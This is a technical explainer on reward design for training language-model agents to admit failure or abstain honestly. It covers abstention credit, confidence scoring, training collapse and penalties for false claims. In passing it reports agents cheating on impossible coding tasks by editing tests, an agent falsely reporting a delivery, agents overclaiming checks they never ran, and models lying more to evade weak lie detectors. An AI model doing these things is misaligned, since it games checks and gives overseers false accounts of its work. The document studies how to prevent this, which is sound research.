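A model that is told the penalty for a wrong answer won't necessarily act on it. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models on maths, medical and science questions with stated penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. A credit stated only in the prompt may therefore have little effect, which is a reason to put it in the training reward.

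### What models learn when abstaining pays

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with a separate run for each value of L.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. So it had learned, at least roughly, to abstain on the puzzles it was likely to get wrong. With a penalty of 20, equivalent to a credit of 0.95, it abstained on every puzzle.

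The run with a penalty of 10 shows why a designer shouldn't judge a credit too early. Around step 80 the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had dropped to 10%. It abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones throughout.

They found a similar but weaker pattern on competition maths with Qwen3.5-4B. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered right answers by only about 1 percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of problems. The researchers also trained one model on a mixture of penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A designer who wants a particular level of caution should probably set the credit before training.

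An admission can also be useful to whoever receives it. For the logic-puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1, asking again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times, raised right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. If a second attempt takes little compute, an honest "I don't know" is worth much more than a wrong answer, and the credit for it should reflect that.

### Three values for the same credit

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. Their usual reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under GRPO, this reward makes abstaining more likely whenever a group contains more wrong answers than right ones, because the group's average reward is then below zero. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1, GRPO treats them the same.

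The model trained with that second, two-valued reward got 60.3% of the questions right and 39.5% wrong, and it had practically stopped abstaining. With the three-valued reward, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong. Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent credit (a) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
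| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that zero credit for abstaining gives the best balance. But they judged the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is exactly what the zero-credit model had been trained to maximize. If each abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with a credit of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the zero-credit model 49.2. The best credit depends on how much an admitted failure is worth in use, which the experiment can't determine.

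The table does show that the model responded sensibly to the credit. Moving from a = 0.5 to a = 0.75 should make it give up answers with a 50–75% chance of being right. It abstained on an additional 9.7% of the questions, and about 63% of the answers it gave up were right, which is within that range. Moving from 0.25 to 0.5 was much more worthwhile, since only about 13% of the answers it gave up were right.

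### When the credit passes the model's accuracy

According to the formula, an agent with no information about a particular task should report failure whenever a is greater than p. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, giving 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and various rewards for "I don't know". Before training, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% right when it had to answer, and Qwen-3-4B got 67.5%.

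| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent credit (a) | Granite: right, abstained | Qwen: right, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1%, 0% | 60.6%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4%, 7% | 60.0%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0%, 78% | 55.7%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% at a credit of 0.375 to 78% at a credit of 0.5, and its accuracy lies between those two values. Qwen, which was more accurate, still answered most questions at a credit of 0.65. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by 10 points, but Granite's jump is far too large to be noise.

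A designer can choose a starting value for the credit *a* by measuring how often the current model is right on the training tasks and setting the credit somewhat below that rate. A credit well above that rate will mostly teach the model to give up.

### Scoring the stated confidence

Instead of choosing a credit, a designer can ask the agent how likely its work is to be right and score the number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. If the model states a confidence of k, the reward is

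1 − (1 − k)² for a right answer, and −k² for a wrong one.

A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at that confidence, but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.1. Damani and colleagues prove that the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

The second half of that result isn't obvious, because a model could also report its confidence accurately by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under this reward, a truthful model whose answer has probability P of being right gets an average reward of P², so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher average reward. The proof requires a bounded penalty. With the logarithmic score, which is unbounded, a deliberately wrong answer can get a higher average reward than an uncertain attempt.

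The same P² gives the value of a check, V. In the worked example without repair, an agent that doesn't check states a confidence of 0.4 and earns 0.16 on average. An agent that checks finds a fault 36% of the time, in which case it states zero and earns nothing. The rest of the time it states 0.625 and earns 0.39 on average. Its overall average is 0.25, or 0.20 after subtracting 0.05 for the check, so V is 0.20 − 0.16 = +0.04.

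That is less than the 0.094 from a perfectly chosen flat credit, but RLCR doesn't require the designer to know p. For the other values of p in the earlier table, V is −0.013 at 0.2, +0.064 at 0.6, +0.037 at 0.8 and +0.002 at 0.9. RLCR makes checking worthwhile at four of the five values, compared with two for a flat credit of 0.4.

Damani and colleagues tried RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, they used questions that need two paragraphs of evidence and removed none, one or both of those paragraphs. The model got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% under a pass-or-fail reward. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, which is still too large to rely on the model's stated confidence.

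Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method on competition maths with a similar confidence-scored model that abstained when its confidence fell below a threshold. The two did equally well when errors weren't penalized, and Mohamadi and colleagues' method did better when they were. If a designer already knows how heavily a wrong answer will be penalized, training for that penalty directly may be the better choice.

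A grader that passes wrong work creates a further problem for a coding agent, because the agent learns to predict whether its patch will pass rather than whether it is right. If the grader passes half of all wrong work, the gain from the check in the worked example falls from 0.09 to about 0.02, which is too little to justify the check.

### Training on tasks that can't be done

Credit for reporting failure also makes infeasible tasks useful for training. Under a plain pass-or-fail reward, every attempt at such a task gets the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from it. Suppose the credit a is 0.4, and in 2 of 8 attempts the agent discovers that a required library is missing and reports it, while in the other 6 it falsely claims success. The average reward is 0.1, so each report has an advantage of +0.3 and each false claim has an advantage of −0.1.

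But an agent that reports failure without checking also earns 0.4, and with less work. Only feasible tasks can discourage this, because an agent that gives up on them loses the chance to earn 1. The training set therefore needs both feasible and infeasible tasks, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell them apart at a glance.

A designer who knows which tasks are infeasible can do better than a flat credit. Suppose half the tasks are infeasible and the agent gets 80% of the feasible ones right. A check lowers the reward by 0.05 and always reveals an infeasible task, but can't find other faults. With a flat credit of 0.4 for reporting, the check is worth +0.15. If a report instead earns 1 on an infeasible task and 0 on a feasible one, always claiming success earns 0.4, always reporting earns 0.5, and checking first earns 0.85, so the value of the check, V, rises to +0.35.

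This works only if the labels are right. In a similar scheme, Wei and colleagues labelled a question as beyond the model's knowledge if all 256 attempts before training had failed, and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on it. With the three-valued reward, this raised the share of wrong answers from 19.4% to 21.9% and lowered the share of right ones. They think the labels went out of date as the model learned. Making a task infeasible on purpose is safer than inferring from the model's failures that it is infeasible.

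Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks from existing coding benchmarks. They had a language model change the expected result of one test, or add a second test that contradicted the first, so that no honest solution could pass. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the altered tests on both the original fix and the unfixed code, and discarded any task where either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed result and 3.4% of those with a contradiction. If such tasks were used for training, the grader would have to score a pass as wrong, since the agent could pass only by cheating.

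### Giving the agent a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues used their tasks to evaluate models, not to train them. The agents could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten submissions with feedback on failures. Their instructions were to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the task. Even so, on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognized them.

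The researchers then let an agent that found an error in the task end the attempt by submitting the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention". The cheating rate fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

Nobody had trained the models with a reward for using this option, so we can't infer the right value of a from the result. It does show that some models will report a problem if they have a recognized way to do so. Part of the effect may come from ending the attempt, because an agent that stops early has fewer chances to cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on these tasks from 33% to 38%.

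However, a generous credit for stopping could encourage an agent to stop when it has nothing useful to report. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists one form of this, "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", among the deceptive behaviours it tests for. Agents can also do too much. In OpenAI's tests of agentic coding, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

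When Zhong and colleagues added the option to stop, performance on the ordinary benchmark fell only slightly. The drop could be larger once stopping earns a reward, so a designer should set aside some solvable tasks and count how often the agent gives up on them.

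## Keeping an agent from learning to abstain always or never

Even a well-chosen credit for abstaining can train the wrong habit. An ideal agent would answer whenever its chance of being right was above the threshold the credit sets. But training only makes recently successful behaviour more common, and in several experiments this led the model to abstain on every task, including ones it could solve, or to stop abstaining.

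Both habits weaken the incentive to check. An agent that always abstains earns the reward a whether or not it runs the test, so V is −c. An agent that never abstains gains from checking only when it finds a fault it can repair, as it would under a plain pass-or-fail reward.

### Why a uniform habit persists

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, abstaining 0.4 and an error 0. In the simplified training model used earlier for partial credit, the push on each outcome is its probability times its advantage.

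Suppose the reward is 1 for success, 0.4 for abstaining and 0 for failure. The push toward success is the success rate multiplied by the gap between the reward for success and the average reward. If 30% of attempts succeed, 40% abstain and 30% fail, the average reward is 0.46 and the push is 0.30 × 0.54, or 0.162. If 1% succeed, 98% abstain and 1% fail, the average is 0.402 and the push is 0.01 × 0.598, or about 0.006. The gap is slightly larger in the second case, but the push is about 27 times weaker because success is so rare. At 99.8% abstention, with the remaining attempts split evenly between success and failure, it is about ten times weaker again.

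Sampling makes this worse. When 98% of attempts abstain, about half of all groups of 32 contain only abstentions, and the model learns nothing from those groups. When 99.8% of attempts abstain, that share rises to 94%.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for any of the three outcomes. As one outcome approaches 100%, the expected update shrinks at least in proportion to the share of attempts that end differently. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had already proved more generally that the expected update for a task vanishes when its rewards barely vary, even if the average reward is far from the best possible.

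The same mechanism can stop a model from learning to abstain. When Jha and colleagues gave Granite-3.3-2B open-ended maths problems, it answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before RL and never afterwards. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After RL with a somewhat lower credit for abstaining, it abstained on 39% of problems, got 26% wrong and got 35% right. The untrained model got more wrong (54%) but also more right (46%).

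Many training setups penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this penalty doesn't pull a collapsing model back. The gradients from the reward and the KL penalty shrink together because both contain the factor h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when h is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when h is 0.001.

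### How hard tasks silence easy ones

A weak training signal explains why a collapse into always or never abstaining lasts, but not how it starts. An update that makes abstaining more likely on one task also makes it more likely on others. If the model could learn whether to abstain on each task separately, it would abstain on the hard ones and answer the rest.

Che and colleagues simulated a model that is right 90% of the time on the easy half of its questions and 20% of the time on the hard half, with a penalty equivalent to a credit of 0.82 for abstaining. Answering everything earns 0.55 on average, always abstaining earns 0.82, and answering only the easy half earns 0.86. Training first moved the model toward abstaining, because that earns more than answering everything. Learning to separate easy questions from hard ones would have added only 0.04, and by then training barely pushed the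 model toward answering, so it ended up answering nothing.

They then tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. The model could still answer them correctly 94–97% of the time when forced to respond. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

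These experiments made collapse likely because the researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything lost points, and the model had to commit to answering or refusing with its first token. An agent that can investigate before deciding might do better. But *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar collapse with ordinary free-text answers.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on Natural Questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a credit of 0.5 for abstaining on a scale from 0 to 1. Abstention rose rapidly while accuracy fell, and in the run with the smallest batches abstention reached 100%. Most of the groups of responses that affected abstention contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, so abstaining always earned the higher reward in those groups.

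Lowering the credit for abstaining doesn't weaken this effect if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 whether the credit is 0.05 or 0.9, because the division cancels the size of the credit. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter search agent with a credit of just 0.05. The agent refused 99.9% of questions, probably for this reason.

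The division causes another distortion when answers are rare. If a group contains one answer and 31 abstentions, the answer's advantage is +5.6 if it is right and −5.6 if it is wrong, whatever the credit for abstaining. Che and colleagues point out that the model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, as if the credit were always 0.5.

Wei and colleagues used the same 1, 0 and −1 reward without a collapse. Their model could get about 60% of its questions right when trained to answer everything, so answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. Gao and colleagues' model started at 39%, where answering earned less on average than abstaining.

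A rising success rate during training can also keep a model from learning to always abstain. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes runs on school maths problems in which a model kept answering because its accuracy passed the threshold within 40 steps. With a harsher penalty, which required 90% accuracy, the model reached only 77–80% accuracy and abstained even on problems it had always solved.

### Changing the objective

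Arora and colleagues' remedy, GracefulRL, keeps the three outcomes but replaces the expected reward with

(1 − a) log P(success) + a log P(no error),

where "no error" means either success or abstention. (They write c for the credit that this reference calls a.) The logarithm helps because its slope is 1/P. As success becomes rare, the slope grows and cancels the shrinking probability.

| Attempts that abstain (the rest split evenly between success and error) | Push toward success, expected reward | Push toward success, GracefulRL |
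|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.162 | 0.471 |
| 98% | 0.006 | 0.594 |
| 99.8% | 0.0006 | 0.599 |

In a group of attempts with S successes and A abstentions, the algorithm gives each success a weight of about (1 − a)/S + a/(S + A), each abstention a/(S + A) and each error zero. It then subtracts the group's average weight. With a = 0.4, an abstention gets a quarter of a success's weight when there are 8 of each, but 2% when there are 30 abstentions and 1 success. The credit for abstaining therefore shrinks automatically as abstentions become more common.

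In the first test, a small neural network in a maze could either try to reach a goal within 50 steps or take an easy passage to a safe square. Reaching the goal earned 1, reaching the safe square earned the credit, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. The goal was always reachable.

Arora and colleagues first tried RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a credit of 0.1, the agent almost stopped using the safe square. With 0.2, which was close to its initial success rate, the agent still sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving. With 0.3 or more, it always went to the safe square. Training with GRPO also collapsed at a credit of 0.4. Rewarding the agent for varying its actions didn't help.

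GracefulRL avoided these collapses and reached the goal more often and with fewer errors than the alternatives. It still needs some successes to learn from. With a credit of 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 attempts per update collapsed, while a run with 64 didn't.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems, with five credits from 0 to 0.8 and a sentence in each prompt indicating how cautious to be. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, and the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with no credit. At a credit of 0.4, a smaller model trained with RLOO learned to abstain on every training problem. The same model trained with GracefulRL solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

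The AIME result is impressive, but the model was less cautious than a credit of 0.8 should make it. Its success rate can't have been above 17.8%, so at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right. The objective itself may be partly responsible. If the model has a chance P of solving a problem and can't tell which attempts will work, it maximizes the expected reward by never answering when P is below the credit a. But the logarithmic objective is highest when the model answers a share (1 − a)/(1 − P) of the time, which is 40% for a = 0.8 and P = 0.5. A designer who switches to this objective should therefore choose the credit by measuring the resulting error rate rather than relying on the usual threshold.

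### Care before an irreversible move

The third experiment, which used Minesweeper, is the closest to checking. A player uncovers squares one at a time, and the number on each uncovered square shows how many mines are next to it. Uncovering a mine ends the game. Arora and colleagues used boards that a player could always finish by deduction alone. Qwen3-4B-Instruct earned 1 if it uncovered every safe square, and the credit if it ran out of turns without hitting a mine.

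| Training method and credit (a) | Errors | Boards completed |
|---|---|---|
| No credit (MaxRL, a related method) | 17.0% | 67.4% |
| GracefulRL, a = 0.25 | 13.4% | 66.0% |
| GracefulRL, a = 0.5 | 6.0% | 77.4% |
| GracefulRL, a = 0.75 | 5.6% | 73.6% |
| RLOO, a = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

With a credit of 0.5, the model made fewer errors and also completed more boards. Arora and colleagues suggest that the credit steered the model toward safer positions, which were easier to finish from. Working out whether a square is safe before uncovering it is a kind of check, and the credit makes that check more valuable because an agent that hits a mine now loses the credit as well as its chance of winning.

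Without a credit, the model made most of its errors late in the game. When too few turns remain to finish safely, only a reckless move has a chance of earning any reward. A coding agent about to run out of turns has the same incentive to submit an untested patch.

The researchers didn't test coding agents or long tasks, and the boundary between safe and unsafe moves is much clearer in Minesweeper than in most software work. Even so, GracefulRL is the most promising of these methods for an agent that has to decide repeatedly whether to continue.

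### Adjusting the credit during training

A simpler approach is to keep the ordinary algorithm and set the credit to a fraction of the agent's current success rate. With a credit of 0.8p, the formula gives a positive V for the previous section's unrepairable-fault example at p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, whereas no fixed credit makes V positive at all four.

The rule was unreliable in practice. Arora and colleagues tried it on the maths problems, using RLOO and a separate running success rate for each level of caution. The smaller model had almost stopped abstaining by step 260. The 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 30% of attempts at first, then abruptly stopped around step 850. The rule prevents the credit from being too high on average, but does nothing to keep the models abstaining.

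Zhang and colleagues gave each question its own credit for refusing to answer. The credit started at 1 − p^γ, where p is how often an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly. Setting the exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, below 1 lowers this starting credit. During training, they lowered the credit when the agent refused more often than expected and raised it when the agent refused less often.

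With γ = 0.2, the agent trained from scratch got 46% right and refused 25%, so the method prevented the collapse that a fixed credit of 0.05 had caused. A second agent, which had first learned from 5,000 examples by a stronger model, got 53% right and 28% wrong, compared with 55% and 44% with no credit. It didn't collapse under fixed credits of up to 0.8 either, so the examples alone may have been enough to prevent collapse.

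Rewarding abstention more on hard questions teaches the agent to recognize them, but it may not make checking worthwhile. With γ = 1, a task the agent solves 20% of the time has an abstention credit of 0.8. In the unrepairable-fault example, V at that success rate is positive only for credits between 0.10 and 0.29, so the agent would do better to abstain without checking. With γ = 0.2, the credit is 0.28, just inside that range, but the credit for a task the agent solves 80% of the time is only 0.04, far too low to make checking worthwhile.

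Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimated the success rate from the current GRPO group, so they did not have to measure it separately. Putting the resulting credit directly into the reward lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%, because a large credit on hard questions raises the group's average reward and so reduces the advantage of a rare correct answer. They therefore adjusted only the advantage of abstentions. This performed slightly better than a fixed credit, but they trained each model only once.

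### Learning to answer before learning to abstain

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, delays most of the training in abstention. In the first half of training, half of the questions have a pass-or-fail reward, and the other half have a reward that depends on the group of attempts at the same question. Under this group-dependent reward, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer if any attempt is right, and the same as a right answer if none is. In the second half of training, every question uses the group-dependent reward.

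| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed credit of 0.5 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Which of these models has the highest total score depends on how much an admitted failure is worth. The pass-or-fail model scores highest if an admitted failure is worth less than about a third of a right answer. KARL scores highest if the value is between about a third and 0.6 of a right answer, and the fixed-credit model scores highest above that.

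The mixture in the first stage is essential. When Gao and colleagues used only the pass-or-fail reward there, the model stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second stage. Groups of four attempts were too small to show reliably which questions the model could answer, and accuracy fell to 32.2%. Training on easy questions produced almost no abstention, since nearly every group contained a right answer.

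KARL's reward has a serious drawback for an agent that checks its work. When any attempt in a group succeeds, an honest report of a fault the agent couldn't repair earns no more than a false claim. If the agent solves a task 40% of the time, 98% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success, so the credit for honest reports does almost nothing to encourage checking on that task.

Che and colleagues go further and remove abstention from training. The model always answers and gives a confidence score, and the designer applies a threshold to that score only when the model is in use. The reward scores confidence as RLCR does but doubles the weight on correctness. Under RLCR, a model that reports its true chance of success, P, gets an average reward of P², so raising P from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003. With the doubled weight, the same improvement adds 0.0103, which gives the model a much stronger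 incentive to keep working on hard tasks.

In runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of easy questions it would answer when deployed rose from 47% to about 80%. However, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the result may not carry over to confidence that the model writes down. This approach suits an agent whose patch can wait for approval, but it is less suitable for one that has to decide halfway through a task whether to delete a file, because a score on the finished work comes too late.

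### What to watch during training

Whichever method a designer uses, the starting model should sometimes succeed and sometimes abstain. A short supervised phase can teach it to do both. Razin and colleagues found that, on some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs before RL gave 96% of the reward obtained by fine-tuning on all of them. Raising the learning rate or the randomness of the samples was not an adequate substitute. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones doesn't help either, since Che and colleagues prove that the expected update per attempt stays the same.

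The average reward is a poor guide, because it rises during a collapse if answering everything earned less than a. More useful warning signs are:

- **The average reward levels off close to a.** This is what an agent that always abstains would earn.
- **The agent abstains on tasks it used to solve.** A designer can set aside a few hundred of these and measure the abstention rate every few steps at first, since Che and colleagues' model collapsed within ten. Requiring an answer on the same tasks shows whether the agent has lost the ability or only the habit.
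- **Abstention disappears on infeasible tasks.** This can happen late, as it did around step 850 in the maths run, so an early plateau is no guarantee.
- **More groups consist entirely of abstentions or entirely of errors.** The model is then learning from fewer and fewer tasks.
- **The agent runs fewer checks before it abstains.** It may have learned to collect the credit without finding out whether its work is wrong.

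## Penalising false claims and grading the report separately

Rewarding an agent for admitting failure works only if the grader can distinguish an admission from a claim of success. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips through an authorized route and report accurately on the delivery. In two recorded attempts, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. The agent apologized for the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". Both attempts got the full reward because the grader checked only the final state.

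A designer can subtract a penalty, L, from the reward whenever the agent says the work is complete and the grader finds that it isn't. Alternatively, the designer can ask for a separate report and reward it for honesty alone. A penalty of the right size can encourage the agent to check its work, while the separate report mostly just keeps an honest agent from losing reward.

### How large the penalty must be

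Suppose a check has found a fault that the agent can't repair. An honest report earns a and a false claim earns w, or q − (1 − q)L, so the honest report earns more only if

L > (q − a)/(1 − q).

A sound grader passes no wrong work, so q is zero and any penalty L is enough. If admitting failure gets no credit, L must be more than 2.33 when the grader passes 70% of wrong work, and more than 9 when it passes 90%. Giving credit for admitting failure reduces the penalty needed. At q = 0.7, a credit of 0.4 lowers the threshold from 2.33 to 1.

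When L is 2.33 and q is 0.7, a false claim earns no reward on average, as it would under a sound pass-or-fail grader. In the worked example, where the agent can repair half the faults it finds, this raises V for a bound reporter from −0.122 to +0.13.

If repair is impossible, the penalty must be larger, because the expected gain from checking must also exceed the 0.05 deducted for the check. V is then 0.36 × (0.3L − 0.7) − 0.05, which is positive only if L is above about 2.8. A penalty between 2.33 and 2.8 would make the agent report any failure it found but give it no reason to look for one.

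These thresholds use an average q. On some tasks the tests are so weak that they never catch a false claim, so no penalty is large enough to deter one. The average is still the right number to use if the agent can't tell which tasks those are, but an agent that can tell will learn to be honest only where the tests are good.

### When the penalty becomes too large

If the grader is sound, admitting failure earns no credit and the agent can't repair anything (q = a = s = 0), an agent that claims completion without checking earns 0.4 − 0.6L on average. Checking lets it avoid the penalty in 36% of attempts, so V is 0.36L − 0.05, which is positive when L is above 0.14.

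At L = 2/3, the unchecked claim earns nothing on average. With any larger penalty, an agent that hasn't checked does better to report the work as unfinished and earn zero. An agent that has checked and found nothing wrong can still gain by claiming completion, so

V = 0.4 − 0.24L − 0.05.

V therefore peaks at 0.19 when L is 2/3 and turns negative when L passes 1.46. Above that, the agent earns the most reward by always reporting failure without checking.

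Credit for abstaining had a similar upper limit, but a penalty copes better with an agent that is usually right. This table uses the same check as before:

| Chance that the work is right (p) | Values of L that make V positive | V at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.47 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 to 1.46 | +0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 to 3.4 | +0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 to 9.4 | +0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 to 21 | +0.01 |

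At p = 0.9, the equivalent credit of 0.5 would give a V of −0.02 because, unlike the penalty, it doesn't widen the gap in reward between right and wrong work.

A weak grader raises the whole range. At p = 0.4, the penalty has to be between 1.28 and 3.92 if the grader passes half of all wrong work, and between 2.80 and 7.19 if it passes 70%. The second range doesn't overlap with the range for a sound grader. If the training set mixes good and weak tests and the agent can tell them apart, a penalty of 3 will encourage it to check its work where the tests are weak and to give up without checking where they are good. Improving the weak tests works better than looking for a compromise penalty.

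An agent that can repair faults shows why a designer shouldn't look at V alone. With a sound grader and s = 0.5, V never falls below +0.13, however large the penalty. But once L is above 1.67, the agent reports its work as unfinished even after a clean check, because the check might have missed something. It claims completion only when it has found and repaired a fault. In 100 attempts, it hands over 18 pieces of work, all initially wrong, and withholds the 40 that were right from the start. The formula exaggerates this effect by assuming that a repair always leaves the work correct, but a large penalty can still produce an agent that checks its work but delivers very little of it.

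### Penalties for correct work

If the grader rejects correct work with probability r, it also penalises honest, accurate claims at that rate, so correct work earns 1 − r(1 + L) on average. With r = 0.1 and L = 2.8, that is 0.62.

Suppose the grader rejects a fraction r of correct work, and the penalty for a false claim is L. If r is greater than 1/(1 + L), even an agent that is certain its work is right gets more reward by reporting it as unfinished. For a penalty of 2.8, this happens when the grader rejects more than about 26% of correct work. If a task's tests require a function name that the description never mentions, r is close to 1, and almost any penalty teaches the agent to report a correct solution as unfinished.

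Removing broken tasks is more urgent with a penalty for false claims. Even if every attempt at a broken task fails, the penalty makes those that claimed completion score below those that reported failure, so the task trains the agent to give up.

### Which false claims to penalize

Penalizing an agent for an honest mistake may seem unfair, and a designer might prefer to penalize only lies. This would be a serious error if the aim is to encourage checking. There are three rules to compare:

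- **A penalty for every false claim.** The agent pays whenever it claims completion and the grader finds a fault, whether or not it knew about the fault.
- **A penalty for known failures.** The agent pays only if it had seen the failure before claiming completion.
- **A penalty for false reports of checking.** The agent pays if it says it ran a check that it didn't run.

The table shows the average reward for a free reporter when the grader passes 70% of wrong work, repair is impossible, admitting failure earns nothing and the penalty is 4.

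| What the agent pays for | Reward without checking | Reward with checking | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| Every false claim | 0.10 | 0.23 | +0.13 |
| Known failures only | 0.82 | 0.518 | −0.302 |
| False reports of checking only | 0.82 | 0.77 | −0.05 |

The penalty for known failures makes a free reporter behave like a bound one, which is good for honesty, but the easiest way for an agent to avoid it is by not testing its work. An agent that never tests never sees a failure, so it can keep submitting wrong patches for 0.7 points each, while an agent that tests loses those 0.7 points every time it finds a fault. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent that doesn't test never incurs it.

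Economists have studied the same problem in companies that sell risky products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to find out how dangerous a product is. Firms learn less when the law makes them disclose what they find than when they can keep bad news to themselves, so mandatory disclosure can leave society worse off than voluntary disclosure. If firms have to pay for all the harm they cause, regardless of what they knew, the two rules lead to the same outcome.

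That last result depends on buyers being indifferent to a risk when they are always compensated, so the comparison with agents is loose. But penalising every false claim resembles strict liability in the relevant way, since the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

A penalty for known failures also requires working out what the agent knew. A judge that reads the transcript can look for a failing test, and a lie detector can look for signs of deception, but both make mistakes. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the labelling process favoured a lie over the truth unless a detector flagged the lie. Under GRPO, the trained model lied much more when the detector caught fewer lies.

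It is easier to establish whether an agent ran the checks it reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count a response as overclaiming if the agent reports work that its transcript shows it didn't do. They asked agents to review a set of files and recorded which files' contents appeared in the output of the agents' tools. An agent that claimed to have read a file it hadn't opened was overclaiming, regardless of its intentions or the quality of its review.

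This makes the penalty for false reports of checking fairly easy to apply, but the penalty does not raise V on its own. The agent can avoid it by not mentioning tests, or make the report true by running a test that could never fail. Smyth and colleagues distinguish explicit false claims from omissions, where the agent doesn't disclose a gap in its review, and omissions were already more common for some models. A designer who uses this penalty should therefore require every report to state what the agent checked. Even then, the agent can honestly report that it ran no tests without being penalised.

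### Combining two penalties

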